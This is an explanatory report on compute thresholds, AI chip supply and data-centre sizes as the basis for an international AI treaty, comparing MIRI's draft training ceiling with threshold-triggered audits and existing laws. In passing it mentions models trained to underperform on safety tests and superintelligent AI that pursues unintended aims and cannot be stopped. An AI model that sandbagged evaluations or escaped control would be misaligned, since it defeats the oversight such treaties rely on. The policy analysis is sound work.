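# Training-compute thresholds and AI chip supply as the basis for a verifiable international treaty

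## What a limit on AI training would count

In a treaty on AI training, states would agree to limit or supervise the making of the most powerful AI models. No such treaty is in force. Most drafts rely on the fact that companies make their most capable models by performing an enormous amount of arithmetic on tens of thousands of specialised chips at once, in very large data centres. A government may have no way to judge how capable or dangerous a rival's unreleased model is, but it has a better chance of finding out how much computation went into the model or how many chips the rival owns.

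A compute threshold is an amount of computation, or "compute", above which some rule applies. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) explain that training compute appeals to regulators because it tends to rise with a model's abilities, a developer can estimate it before training begins, and an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can check it without seeing the model. They also call it an imperfect proxy for risk, though how imperfect is still disputed.

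### What happens in a training run

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed scheme for combining them. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts the next token, and a program measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This process repeats across trillions of tokens. Developers call this long first stage pre-training. Post-training follows, and includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program reinforces whatever led to success. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference.

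The unit for all this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication or an addition. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so two FLOP. Working backwards from the error to the corrections costs about four more. That gives the rule of thumb for the total:

**training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

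Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, puts the model's training compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which under the rule implies about 16 trillion tokens of text. Because the rule multiplies parameters by tokens, a model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, needs a hundred times the computation.

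The rule holds for dense models, in which every parameter works on every token. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design that switches on only some of the parameters for each token, and for these Erben and colleagues would count only the active ones. For BitNet, an experimental model design that replaces most multiplications with additions of very simple numbers, they suggest that the rule's factor of 6 might fall to 0.16. They derive that figure from energy use rather than a count of operations, which is a questionable way to count FLOP. A treaty would have to say which method applies.

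### From operations to chips

The same total can be worked out from the hardware, with no knowledge of the model at all:

**training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

FLOP/s measures a chip's speed in operations per second, and the formula uses the maximum on the maker's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that maximum achieved in practice. Erben and colleagues say it is usually 20% to 60% for language models, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data to arrive from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. They estimate that a modern training run lasts two to four months.

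A training run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked, would take roughly 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips to complete in 90 days. The H100 dates from 2022 and is still the standard unit of comparison. It performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 396 trillion at 40% utilisation. Over the 7.8 million seconds in 90 days, each chip therefore contributes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, and dividing 10^26 by that number gives the chip count. A single AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a guide from the non-profit institute Epoch AI, so the 32,000 chips would draw about 32 megawatts before cooling. At the H100's release price of $34,000, they would cost $1.1 billion.

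The answer moves a good deal with the assumptions:

| Version of the 10^26 run | H100s needed |
| --- | --- |
| 90 days, 40% utilisation, 16-bit numbers | 32,000 |
| Utilisation of 20% | 65,000 |
| Utilisation of 60% | 22,000 |
| 30 days | 97,000 |
| One year | 8,000 |
| 8-bit numbers | 16,000 |

Chips work about twice as fast on numbers with half as many bits, and developers have found ways to train with less and less precision. A limit on total FLOP doesn't account for this, because an operation on a shorter number still counts as one operation. A limit on chip speed has to specify the number format, because otherwise the same chip will have two or three different speeds.

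The cheapest way to use fewer chips is to train for longer, but this has limits. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but Erben and colleagues report a common view that no run is likely to last more than a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take almost four years on 2,048 H100s, as many chips as the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and the new model would be badly out of date by the time it was finished.

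The two formulas are useful to an inspector because they draw on different records. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. The model's parameter count and the amount of training text imply 4 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, those chips would need 71 days to perform that much computation, which is an ordinary length for a training run. If the compute estimates from a developer's model and hardware records differed by a factor of five, the inspector would have reason to ask why.

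### Why the chips are special and why they sit together

One H100 at 40% utilisation would need about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Ordinary computer processors are much slower at this work because they are built to carry out varied instructions quickly, a few at a time. Training consists almost entirely of multiplying large grids of numbers, which splits into thousands of identical small steps that AI chips perform at the same time. Replacing the 32,000 chips in the example with processors a thousand times slower than an H100 would take 32 million processors and increase the electricity bill accordingly. Proposals can therefore exempt laptops and office servers.

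The chips must also exchange data constantly. Llama's 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fill 810 gigabytes, about ten times the memory of an H100, and training needs several times more memory for intermediate results. So developers spread each copy of the model over many chips and run many copies in parallel on different portions of the text. After each portion, the copies must pool their corrections before any of them can continue, or they would become different models. A slow connection anywhere leaves expensive chips idle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* argues that comparing chips by operations alone is incomplete, since AI work also depends heavily on moving data between pieces of hardware.

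A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to share one task, and the easiest way to get fast links is to put all the chips in one building or on one campus. Training across several sites over slower links is possible, but engineers disagree about how much efficiency is lost. At one site, tens of thousands of chips drawing a kilowatt each need a substation and industrial cooling. By contrast, companies can spread inference over many smaller sites because each request needs only a few chips.

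With newer chips, a training run needs fewer processors and less power. The first cluster at Colossus 2, a Memphis site owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, has about 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 processors and draws 210 megawatts, according to a company filing cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Each of those processors does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so the 10^26 run would need about 13,000 of them and 25 megawatts. Any rule that counts chips therefore needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which expresses a chip's capacity as a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* bases the conversion on speed with 8-bit numbers, at which an H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations per second, double the 16-bit figure in the example.

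### How large the largest runs and clusters are

Developers rarely publish their training compute any more, so figures for the largest runs are estimates. By Epoch AI's estimate, the largest known run took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It produced Grok 4, which SpaceXAI (then called xAI) released in July 2025. The run used five times as much compute as the worked example, equivalent to some 160,000 H100s running for 90 days. The first model over 10^26 FLOP was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected from the trend that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. That count covers only announced models whose compute outsiders can estimate.

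The record may well be out of date. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the largest runs had kept growing at that pace after Grok 4, one of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP would exist by now. Either a company has completed a run that large without disclosing it, or the growth of the largest runs has slowed.

Some evidence suggests that very good models need less compute. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. A reply there pointed out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them. Even so, it covers some models that advanced the state of the art, and a treaty with a threshold of 10^26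 FLOP would have missed them.

Buildings are harder to keep private than training runs. Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and its latest figures for the five with the most computing capacity are these:

| Data centre | Owner | H100-equivalents (estimate) | Power for computing (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
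| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

These numbers are approximate. An estimate of computing power in megawatts falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Power is only a loose guide to computation. Amazon's site draws more power than Oracle's but has a fifth less computing capacity, largely because the two use different chips. The record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, in Epoch AI's data.

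If all of Colossus 2 worked on one run at 40% utilisation, it would pass 10^26 FLOP in about two days. In 90 days it would reach 4.5 × 10^27, nine times the estimate for Grok 4. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site of December 2025 could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, more than twenty times a month. These calculations do not show that anyone is using a whole site this way. Companies divide such sites among many jobs, including experiments and inference, and several customers may share one. A treaty therefore has to choose whether to regulate what a site could do or what its owner has done with it.

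### What a treaty could count

The total FLOP in a training run is the quantity closest to what worries people, since it belongs to a particular model, but it is hard to decide where a run begins and ends. In 2024, Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training. They found that later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and because other companies often do it after release, a regulator would have to measure the same model repeatedly. Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, and Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that the link between pre-training and ability had weakened. They would count all computation that directly changes the final model's parameters, but exclude abandoned experiments and the computation used to generate artificial training text with another model.

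Choices about what to count can create loopholes. If a developer trained ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combined them into one mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide computation, but they know of no one who has. A treaty between rivals would still have to assume that someone will try.

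The speed of a cluster, in FLOP/s, is easier to establish. An inspector can calculate it before any training starts from the number and type of chips and the links between them. Multiplying speed by time also gives an upper bound on the training compute a cluster can supply. To stop any cluster from reaching 10^26 FLOP within a year at 40% utilisation, states would have to limit each one to about 8,000 H100s. That is half of what Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and less than a hundredth of Colossus 2. The same machines also run chatbots for customers, so a cap this low would restrict a lot of activity that it was not meant to cover. A treaty would also need a tighter definition of a cluster than the one Epoch AI uses for its survey, which treats buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them.

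Possession of chips is the broadest thing to count, because it includes chips in warehouses and small server rooms, which their owner might later bring together. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so the 32,000 in the worked example are about one in 600. A gap of that size would stand out only in a very complete register. The register also would not show what owners do with their chips.

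### What a treaty could require

Whatever quantity a treaty counts, the rule attached to it can be mild or severe. A reporting rule requires developers to tell an authority about any training run they plan above the threshold, and perhaps to share test results. Monitoring goes further by giving inspectors a way to check for themselves what the chips are doing. Under a licensing rule, developers need permission before they start a run, and the authority can refuse it or attach conditions. The most severe rule is a ban on runs above the threshold.

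States could also combine these, and apply them to the use of a model as well as its training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on any activity that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months, such as a duty to test whether a new model would make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, and to deal with the danger before releasing the model widely. Checking such a rule means confirming both that the declared work is what its owner says it is and that there is no undeclared work. The paper also cautions that, for any compute threshold, inspectors could prove beyond doubt that a model took fewer operations than the threshold without settling whether the threshold was set at the right level.

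The stricter the rule, the more harm an error does. If the threshold catches a harmless model, a reporting rule only adds paperwork for the developer, while a ban prevents the model from being trained. If a dangerous training run escapes the rule, the result under a reporting rule is an incomplete registry, but under a ban one state gains what the others gave up. A ban therefore needs a better-placed threshold and much stronger verification than a reporting rule.

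The main positions on a treaty differ on these options. Supporters of a ceiling would ban all training above a fixed number of FLOP. Others would allow large runs and use the threshold only to identify developers who must report, test and secure their models. A more recent proposal would slow progress by limiting the share of computing that companies may spend on AI research and let them use the rest to serve customers. Critics of compute as a measure would base the rules on something else, such as what a model can do. Another group would use the supply of chips as leverage to bring countries into an agreement and keep them there, which China objects to. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether dangerous abilities will keep needing large training runs, whether those runs must happen in one place, whether anyone can track new chips from the factory and find existing data centres, and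 whether inspectors can tell what chips are doing without learning their owners' secrets.

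## The case for a ceiling on training runs

Supporters of a ban on training above a fixed number of FLOP fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is AI much better than people at every kind of thinking. They worry that such a system might pursue aims its makers never intended and be impossible to stop. The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that studies this danger. Its 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), contains the full text of a draft treaty, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each.

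### Why the limit falls on computation

MIRI's staff would rather limit what models can do. But as MIRI explains in a post on its choice of thresholds, developers learn what a model can do only by training it, and a dangerous enough model might be impossible to contain once it exists. A treaty would then have to police inference as well, because running the model could cause a catastrophe, and policing inference takes more intrusive inspection than limiting training.

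Developers can use scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict how accurately a larger model will guess the next token. MIRI gives two reasons why negotiators can't use these formulas to decide where to set a limit. First, nobody has a reliable way to predict from next-token accuracy whether, for example, a model could do AI research by itself. Second, the predictions depend on training methods and data quality staying fixed, and both are improving quickly.

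Tests for dangerous abilities have a different weakness. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) point out that aviation regulators can calculate risk from a long record of known failures, while testers of AI models can look only for dangers that someone has already thought of. They propose using tests only to revise the ceiling. If a new model matched an older one's scores with less computation, regulators could lower the ceiling.

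Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver doesn't know how far away the edge is, but it gets closer every second, so they should brake. How persuasive this is depends on how likely you think a catastrophe is. Scher and his co-authors think a 10% chance of human extinction would be more than enough reason to brake, since nuclear regulators refuse risks hundreds of times smaller. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks, though most respondents gave a lower chance.

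Supporters of a ceiling argue that nobody can say which run would be dangerous, but then nobody can promise that a run just below the ceiling is safe either. MIRI admits this, and calls its ceiling of 10^24 FLOP a "gamble" that this much compute will not be enough to produce ASI with the methods and data available when the treaty begins.

### What the MIRI draft would ban

The United States and China would lead a coalition and, at first, be the only members of its Executive Council. The Council would decide by consensus, so either country could veto rules proposed by a technical body. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a threshold immediately for up to thirty days. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they think both countries are indispensable. They estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that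 a pact between the two countries that ignored everyone else would last perhaps a couple of years. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, had a council of fifteen states that made most decisions by majority vote.

The core of the agreement is a set of limits on training:

- No one may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- No one may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training.
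- From 10^22 FLOP upwards, a developer must hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

A run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, by MIRI's estimate, and would occupy about 325 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Today's largest runs are far larger. Scher and colleagues put the ceiling just under the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used for V3. They wanted a margin because they imagined the agreement taking effect one to two years later, when better methods would produce more capable models with the same computation.

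The separate limit on post-training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them for anyone to download. A treaty can't recall the downloaded copies, but it can forbid anyone to improve them substantially.

Arms control offers precedents for numerical limits, including limits below what states already have. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 obliged its parties to scrap dozens of large warships. Scher is cautious about such comparisons because governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI, and most people do not yet regard AI as a weapon. AI also involves far more money than did the chemicals that states banned to protect the ozone layer.

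### The sixteen-chip rule

States can't enforce these limits without knowing where the chips are. The draft therefore requires any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to sit in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would notice the rule. The number follows from how long a group that small would need to break the training limits. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, its speed is:

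**16 × 990 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 FLOP/s**

At that speed the chips take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume faster computation, with 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, and get 7.3 days and two years.

| Limit in the draft | 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 8-bit numbers, 50% utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 18 days | 7 days |
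| 10^23 FLOP (post-training ban) | 183 days | 73 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (training ban) | 5 years | 2 years |

The rule protects the ban on new models fairly well, because few developers would wait two years for a model that was modest when they started. It protects the post-training ban much less. Someone with sixteen chips in an ordinary office could download a powerful model and push its further training past the legal limit within two and a half to six months, without owning enough hardware to trigger an inspection. Lowering the limit to eight H100s, which the authors mention as a possibility, would only double those times. Several groups of sixteen chips working together over a network would count as one cluster under the draft, wherever they were located, but inspectors would still have to find them.

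If the whole of Colossus 2 worked on one run at 40% utilisation, it would cross 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour. Occasional visits would be useless at such large sites, so the draft provides for continuous on-site monitoring and requires owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors can't verify. Otherwise, owners keep their chips and may go on running existing models for customers. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips instead. A state that broke the agreement would then have to rebuild its chip industry first, which might take a decade or more. They decided that monitoring was feasible and that the extra warning time wasn't clearly worth the loss of today's AI services.

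The plan for gathering the chips starts with the biggest sites. Authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The rest, down to 16 H100-equivalents, would take up to two years. But the treaty gives states only 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, so on this timetable many states would be in breach by the fifth month even if they acted in good faith.

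### Why the draft restricts research too

A fixed ceiling weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would fit under the 10^24 ceiling in a little over four years, and under the monitoring threshold about four years after that. Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to inspect home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

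Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the model design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. Another such jump might come without warning. A very different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, and limits on training compute would then barely constrain it.

The draft restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. A division of the technical body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to ban. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. Monitored training runs could use only techniques on an approved list, so if inspectors found a new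 method in a developer's code, it would be evidence of forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues think the number of people to watch is manageable. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In his talk, however, Scher called verifying a research ban one of the plan's weak points. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach for years and leave little for an intelligence agency to find, although the limits on chips would make it harder for them to test their ideas at scale.

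The draft lets existing models keep running on the grounds that, as of August 2025, there was no obvious sign that they could do much to advance ASI research. That reasoning is now out of date, because AI does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. If states adopted the text today, they would ban human researchers from work that permitted models might carry out on permitted chips. They would also have to restrict some inference, which is the harder monitoring job that early action was meant to avoid.

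### Entry, enforcement and exit

The authors do not expect states to sign all this at once, so they sketch a path of six stages. The US and China begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then exchange confidential lists of important systems and data centres, and warn each other before large training runs. In the third stage they negotiate the limits and test methods of checking chips. The full agreement takes effect in the fourth stage. The fifth is for solving the safety problems and the sixth, if that succeeds, is for building superintelligence with care.

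Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the ban open, but suggest that researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue intended goals, should first have years of proven success. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they present the agreement as one way to carry out a public statement from late 2025. Its tens of thousands of signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely.

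Any party that suspects a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a dangerous project, parties could resort to "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. These powers would also apply to states that never joined. A state could leave only after giving twelve months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large clusters. The authors found no real precedent for this last condition.

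A challenge inspection requires the consensus of the Executive Council, so the US and China could each block inspections on their own soil, where inspections matter most. Under the fifteen-member version, a majority could have overruled them. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the two powers' intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learns, and on the threat of unilateral action. That may well be realistic, but the agreement would then work more like mutual deterrence than like a court between the two main parties.

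### Why the ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits from four proposals. The table's bracketed H100 figures assume 16-bit numbers, and its last column uses the compute estimates given earlier.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on cluster speed | Known models over the ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
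| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100s | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 4 and dozens more |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given | Llama 3.1 405B, Grok 3, Grok 4 |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s), ban above 10^19 (10,000) | None with a public estimate |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s), ban above 10^20 (100,000) | None with a public estimate |

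Al Ramiah and colleagues' figure is the least firm of the four because they mention 10^25 only as an example of the ceilings in regulatory proposals. Andrea Miotti and colleagues first released *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, and Anthony Aguirre published his essay *Keep the Future Human* in 2025.

No one has measured where danger begins, so none of these numbers is based on such a measurement. They differ mainly in what each is meant to stop. MIRI wants to keep new models less capable than existing ones, so its ceiling must be below the compute used in the largest past runs. Miotti and Aguirre would let licensed developers build models about as large as the largest known today and ban anything larger. MIRI's ban therefore starts at a tenth of the compute at which Miotti and Aguirre would first require a licence.

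A high threshold is also easier to enforce. MIRI notes that a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips is much easier to spot than one of 10^24 FLOP on 1,000, but gives this little weight. In 2023 Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium at 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a thousand times lower than Miotti's later figure. Training methods improved in the meantime, so each operation achieved more, which on safety grounds would argue for a lower limit. The figure probably rose because a limit of 10^24 would by then have outlawed dozens of models already in use.

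Each proposal also includes rules besides the ceiling. *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems from improving other AI systems. One critic in an online discussion of the plan found this rule too onerous because its definitions seem to cover nearly every useful model, including ChatGPT. Aguirre would limit inference as well as training, and his upper speed limit is meant for running models.

The speed limit in *A Narrow Path* is stricter than the ceiling. A cluster running at the maximum of 10^19 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation, would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. The same cluster would have needed four years to train Grok 4, which is well under the ceiling. Without such a limit, a ban at 10^27 would restrict little at present, since most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models stayed at or below a tenth of that figure, and nearly all the restriction would have to come from the licences.

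### What the authors concede

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their plan, the world would give up benefits from more capable AI, the US would lose its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and governments would gain powers that they could abuse. Politicians may also dismiss the ban as extreme. As a commenter under MIRI's post observed, it begins at a tenth of the computation at which the EU's AI Act presumes a serious risk, and at a hundredth of the threshold in California's law on frontier models.

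On lost benefits, the authors reply that people could keep using today's models and that the technical body could exempt safe projects from the ceiling, for instance in medicine or self-driving cars. This helps where a specialised model is enough, but not where the benefits require a more capable general model. In those cases, the authors judge that the risk outweighs the benefits.

How much the American lead matters depends on whether one expects superintelligence to be controllable. Scher argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, but a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner along with everyone else, so being first to build it is worth nothing. A government that shares this view loses little by stopping, but one that expects to keep control of its systems would see its lead as the main reason to continue, and would probably sign a treaty only if it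 feared that its rival was about to win.

The authors argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian power than a treaty would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with hardly any public oversight. The authors would limit the treaty's new government powers through narrow mandates, transparency and joint control by several states. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away or never comes, citizens would be living with monitored researchers, secret-research laws and a joint American and Chinese veto over every sizeable training run, all to guard against a threat that was not imminent.

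## The case for a threshold that triggers scrutiny

A ceiling would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than a set number of operations. Many supporters of compute thresholds instead want the threshold to trigger scrutiny. A developer whose training run crossed it would have to notify an authority, let outsiders test the model and open its security to audit. What happened next would depend on the results.

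### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for this arrangement. They argue that compute is hard to game, as well as easy to calculate in advance and open to outside checks. If the law used test scores instead, a developer could choose easy tests or train its model to do badly on them without losing anything of value. A developer that cuts its compute gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same. Methods do improve, but Heim and Koessler regard that as ordinary progress rather than evasion. The distinction would matter less in a treaty, since a state that wanted to stay under the threshold would have a strong incentive to look for such improvements.

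Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a compute threshold applies to few developers. Heim and Koessler put the cost of chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP at about $70 million in 2024, and a tenth of that for 10^25, assuming an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call optimistic. At 40% utilisation, the same rent gives about $125 million for the larger run. At either cost, universities and most start-ups are well below the threshold. They will get closer to it over time, because the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles roughly every two years.

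The weak point of a compute threshold is its link to risk. More computation usually lowers a model's prediction error, lower error usually means more ability, and more ability usually means more danger, but each step has exceptions. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society has prepared. Critics think the connection is too loose even for a filter. Heim and Koessler conclude only that a crude measure should trigger light duties that regulators can reverse. In their view, developers who cross the threshold should have to notify regulators, test the model and assess its risks, and the findings should determine the safeguards. They would let a few precautions start automatically, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft, as long as the developer could drop them if the model proved harmless.

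Other regulators already use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act makes online platforms assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU. Officials use the threshold to decide where to look first, not to declare a platform with 44 million users safe.

### A treaty with conditions attached

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, build a treaty on this idea. It would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. A network of these institutes would set the compute threshold, decide how to count towards it and revise it. Any developer above the line would face audits of three things:

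- **The model.** Public testers with access to its inner workings would examine it at intervals during development, as well as at the end.
- **Security.** Accredited private auditors would check how well the developer protects its code, data and model parameters.
- **Governance.** Auditors would review the developer's plans for handling risks and emergencies, and its safety culture. The last idea comes from the nuclear industry, where international inspectors interview staff about their attitudes to risk.

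If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to make sure development paused. The rules would ideally cover military and government projects as well as companies, and both the US and China would have to join. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute each customer used.

Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to the institutes. The international proposals they reviewed start regulating at thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, and some add higher thresholds. In a draft by Tolga Bilge, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt such a laboratory.

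A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated should find this treaty easier to sign than a ban, because it would expect its companies to pass the tests. But the tests may not be good enough for a treaty to rely on. Britain's AI institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Luca Righetti, whose work the paper discusses, points out that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can may still be harmless. For example, a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon.

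The treaty puts the burden of proof on the developer, since the institutes "should be convinced" that the risk is acceptable. Nobody could meet a strict version of that standard today, so it would turn the threshold into a ban, while a loose version would amount to a reporting rule that gives testers unusually good access. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that institutes could also ask for a safety case, a structured argument that the risks stay below set levels. The US nuclear regulator, for example, wants the chance of damage to a reactor's core kept below one in 10,000 a year. Heim and Koessler consider estimates of this kind for AI far too immature to be the sole basis for any decision.

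MIRI's objection to capability limits applies here too. Testing during development helps, but a model might already be dangerous when the testers reach it.

Secrecy may also prevent institutes from examining foreign models closely, so each would have to accept the others' test results. The American and British institutes have jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but they belong to close allies. Under a treaty, Washington would have to trust a Chinese finding that a Chinese model was safe, and Beijing would have to trust American findings about American models. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), the EU has backed a plan for an international body to monitor AI safety. Finland and Norway lead the plan, and 20 other countries have signed it. The US government, however, opposes international regulation of AI.

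### Thresholds already in law

Legislators have used compute thresholds at home since 2023, almost always to trigger duties rather than to forbid training.

| Rule | Line | Who has the fullest duties | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Any company above the line | Revoked in January 2025 |
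| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Any provider above the line, unless it shows that its model poses no systemic risk | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Developers with revenue of at least $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American order required companies to tell the government about planned training runs, how they protected the finished model, and what their safety tests had found. It didn't require them to run safety tests, though a company that had run none would have looked careless.

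The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced ones and so poses a "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and its hardware. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as its number of users. Heim and Koessler consider the scheme close to what they recommend.

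Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Uuk's newsletter describes criticism of the Commission's slow enforcement of the Act and the few resources it has for the job. According to the European Parliament's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025), the Commission had not requested technical standards for general-purpose models by October, and companies follow a code of practice instead.

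California combines compute with revenue so that its strictest rules fall on large companies, as the Center for Data Innovation explains in a comparison of these laws. This leaves gaps. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October that DeepSeek's latest models fell below the threshold, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. From 2027, a state agency must report each year on whether the threshold still makes sense.

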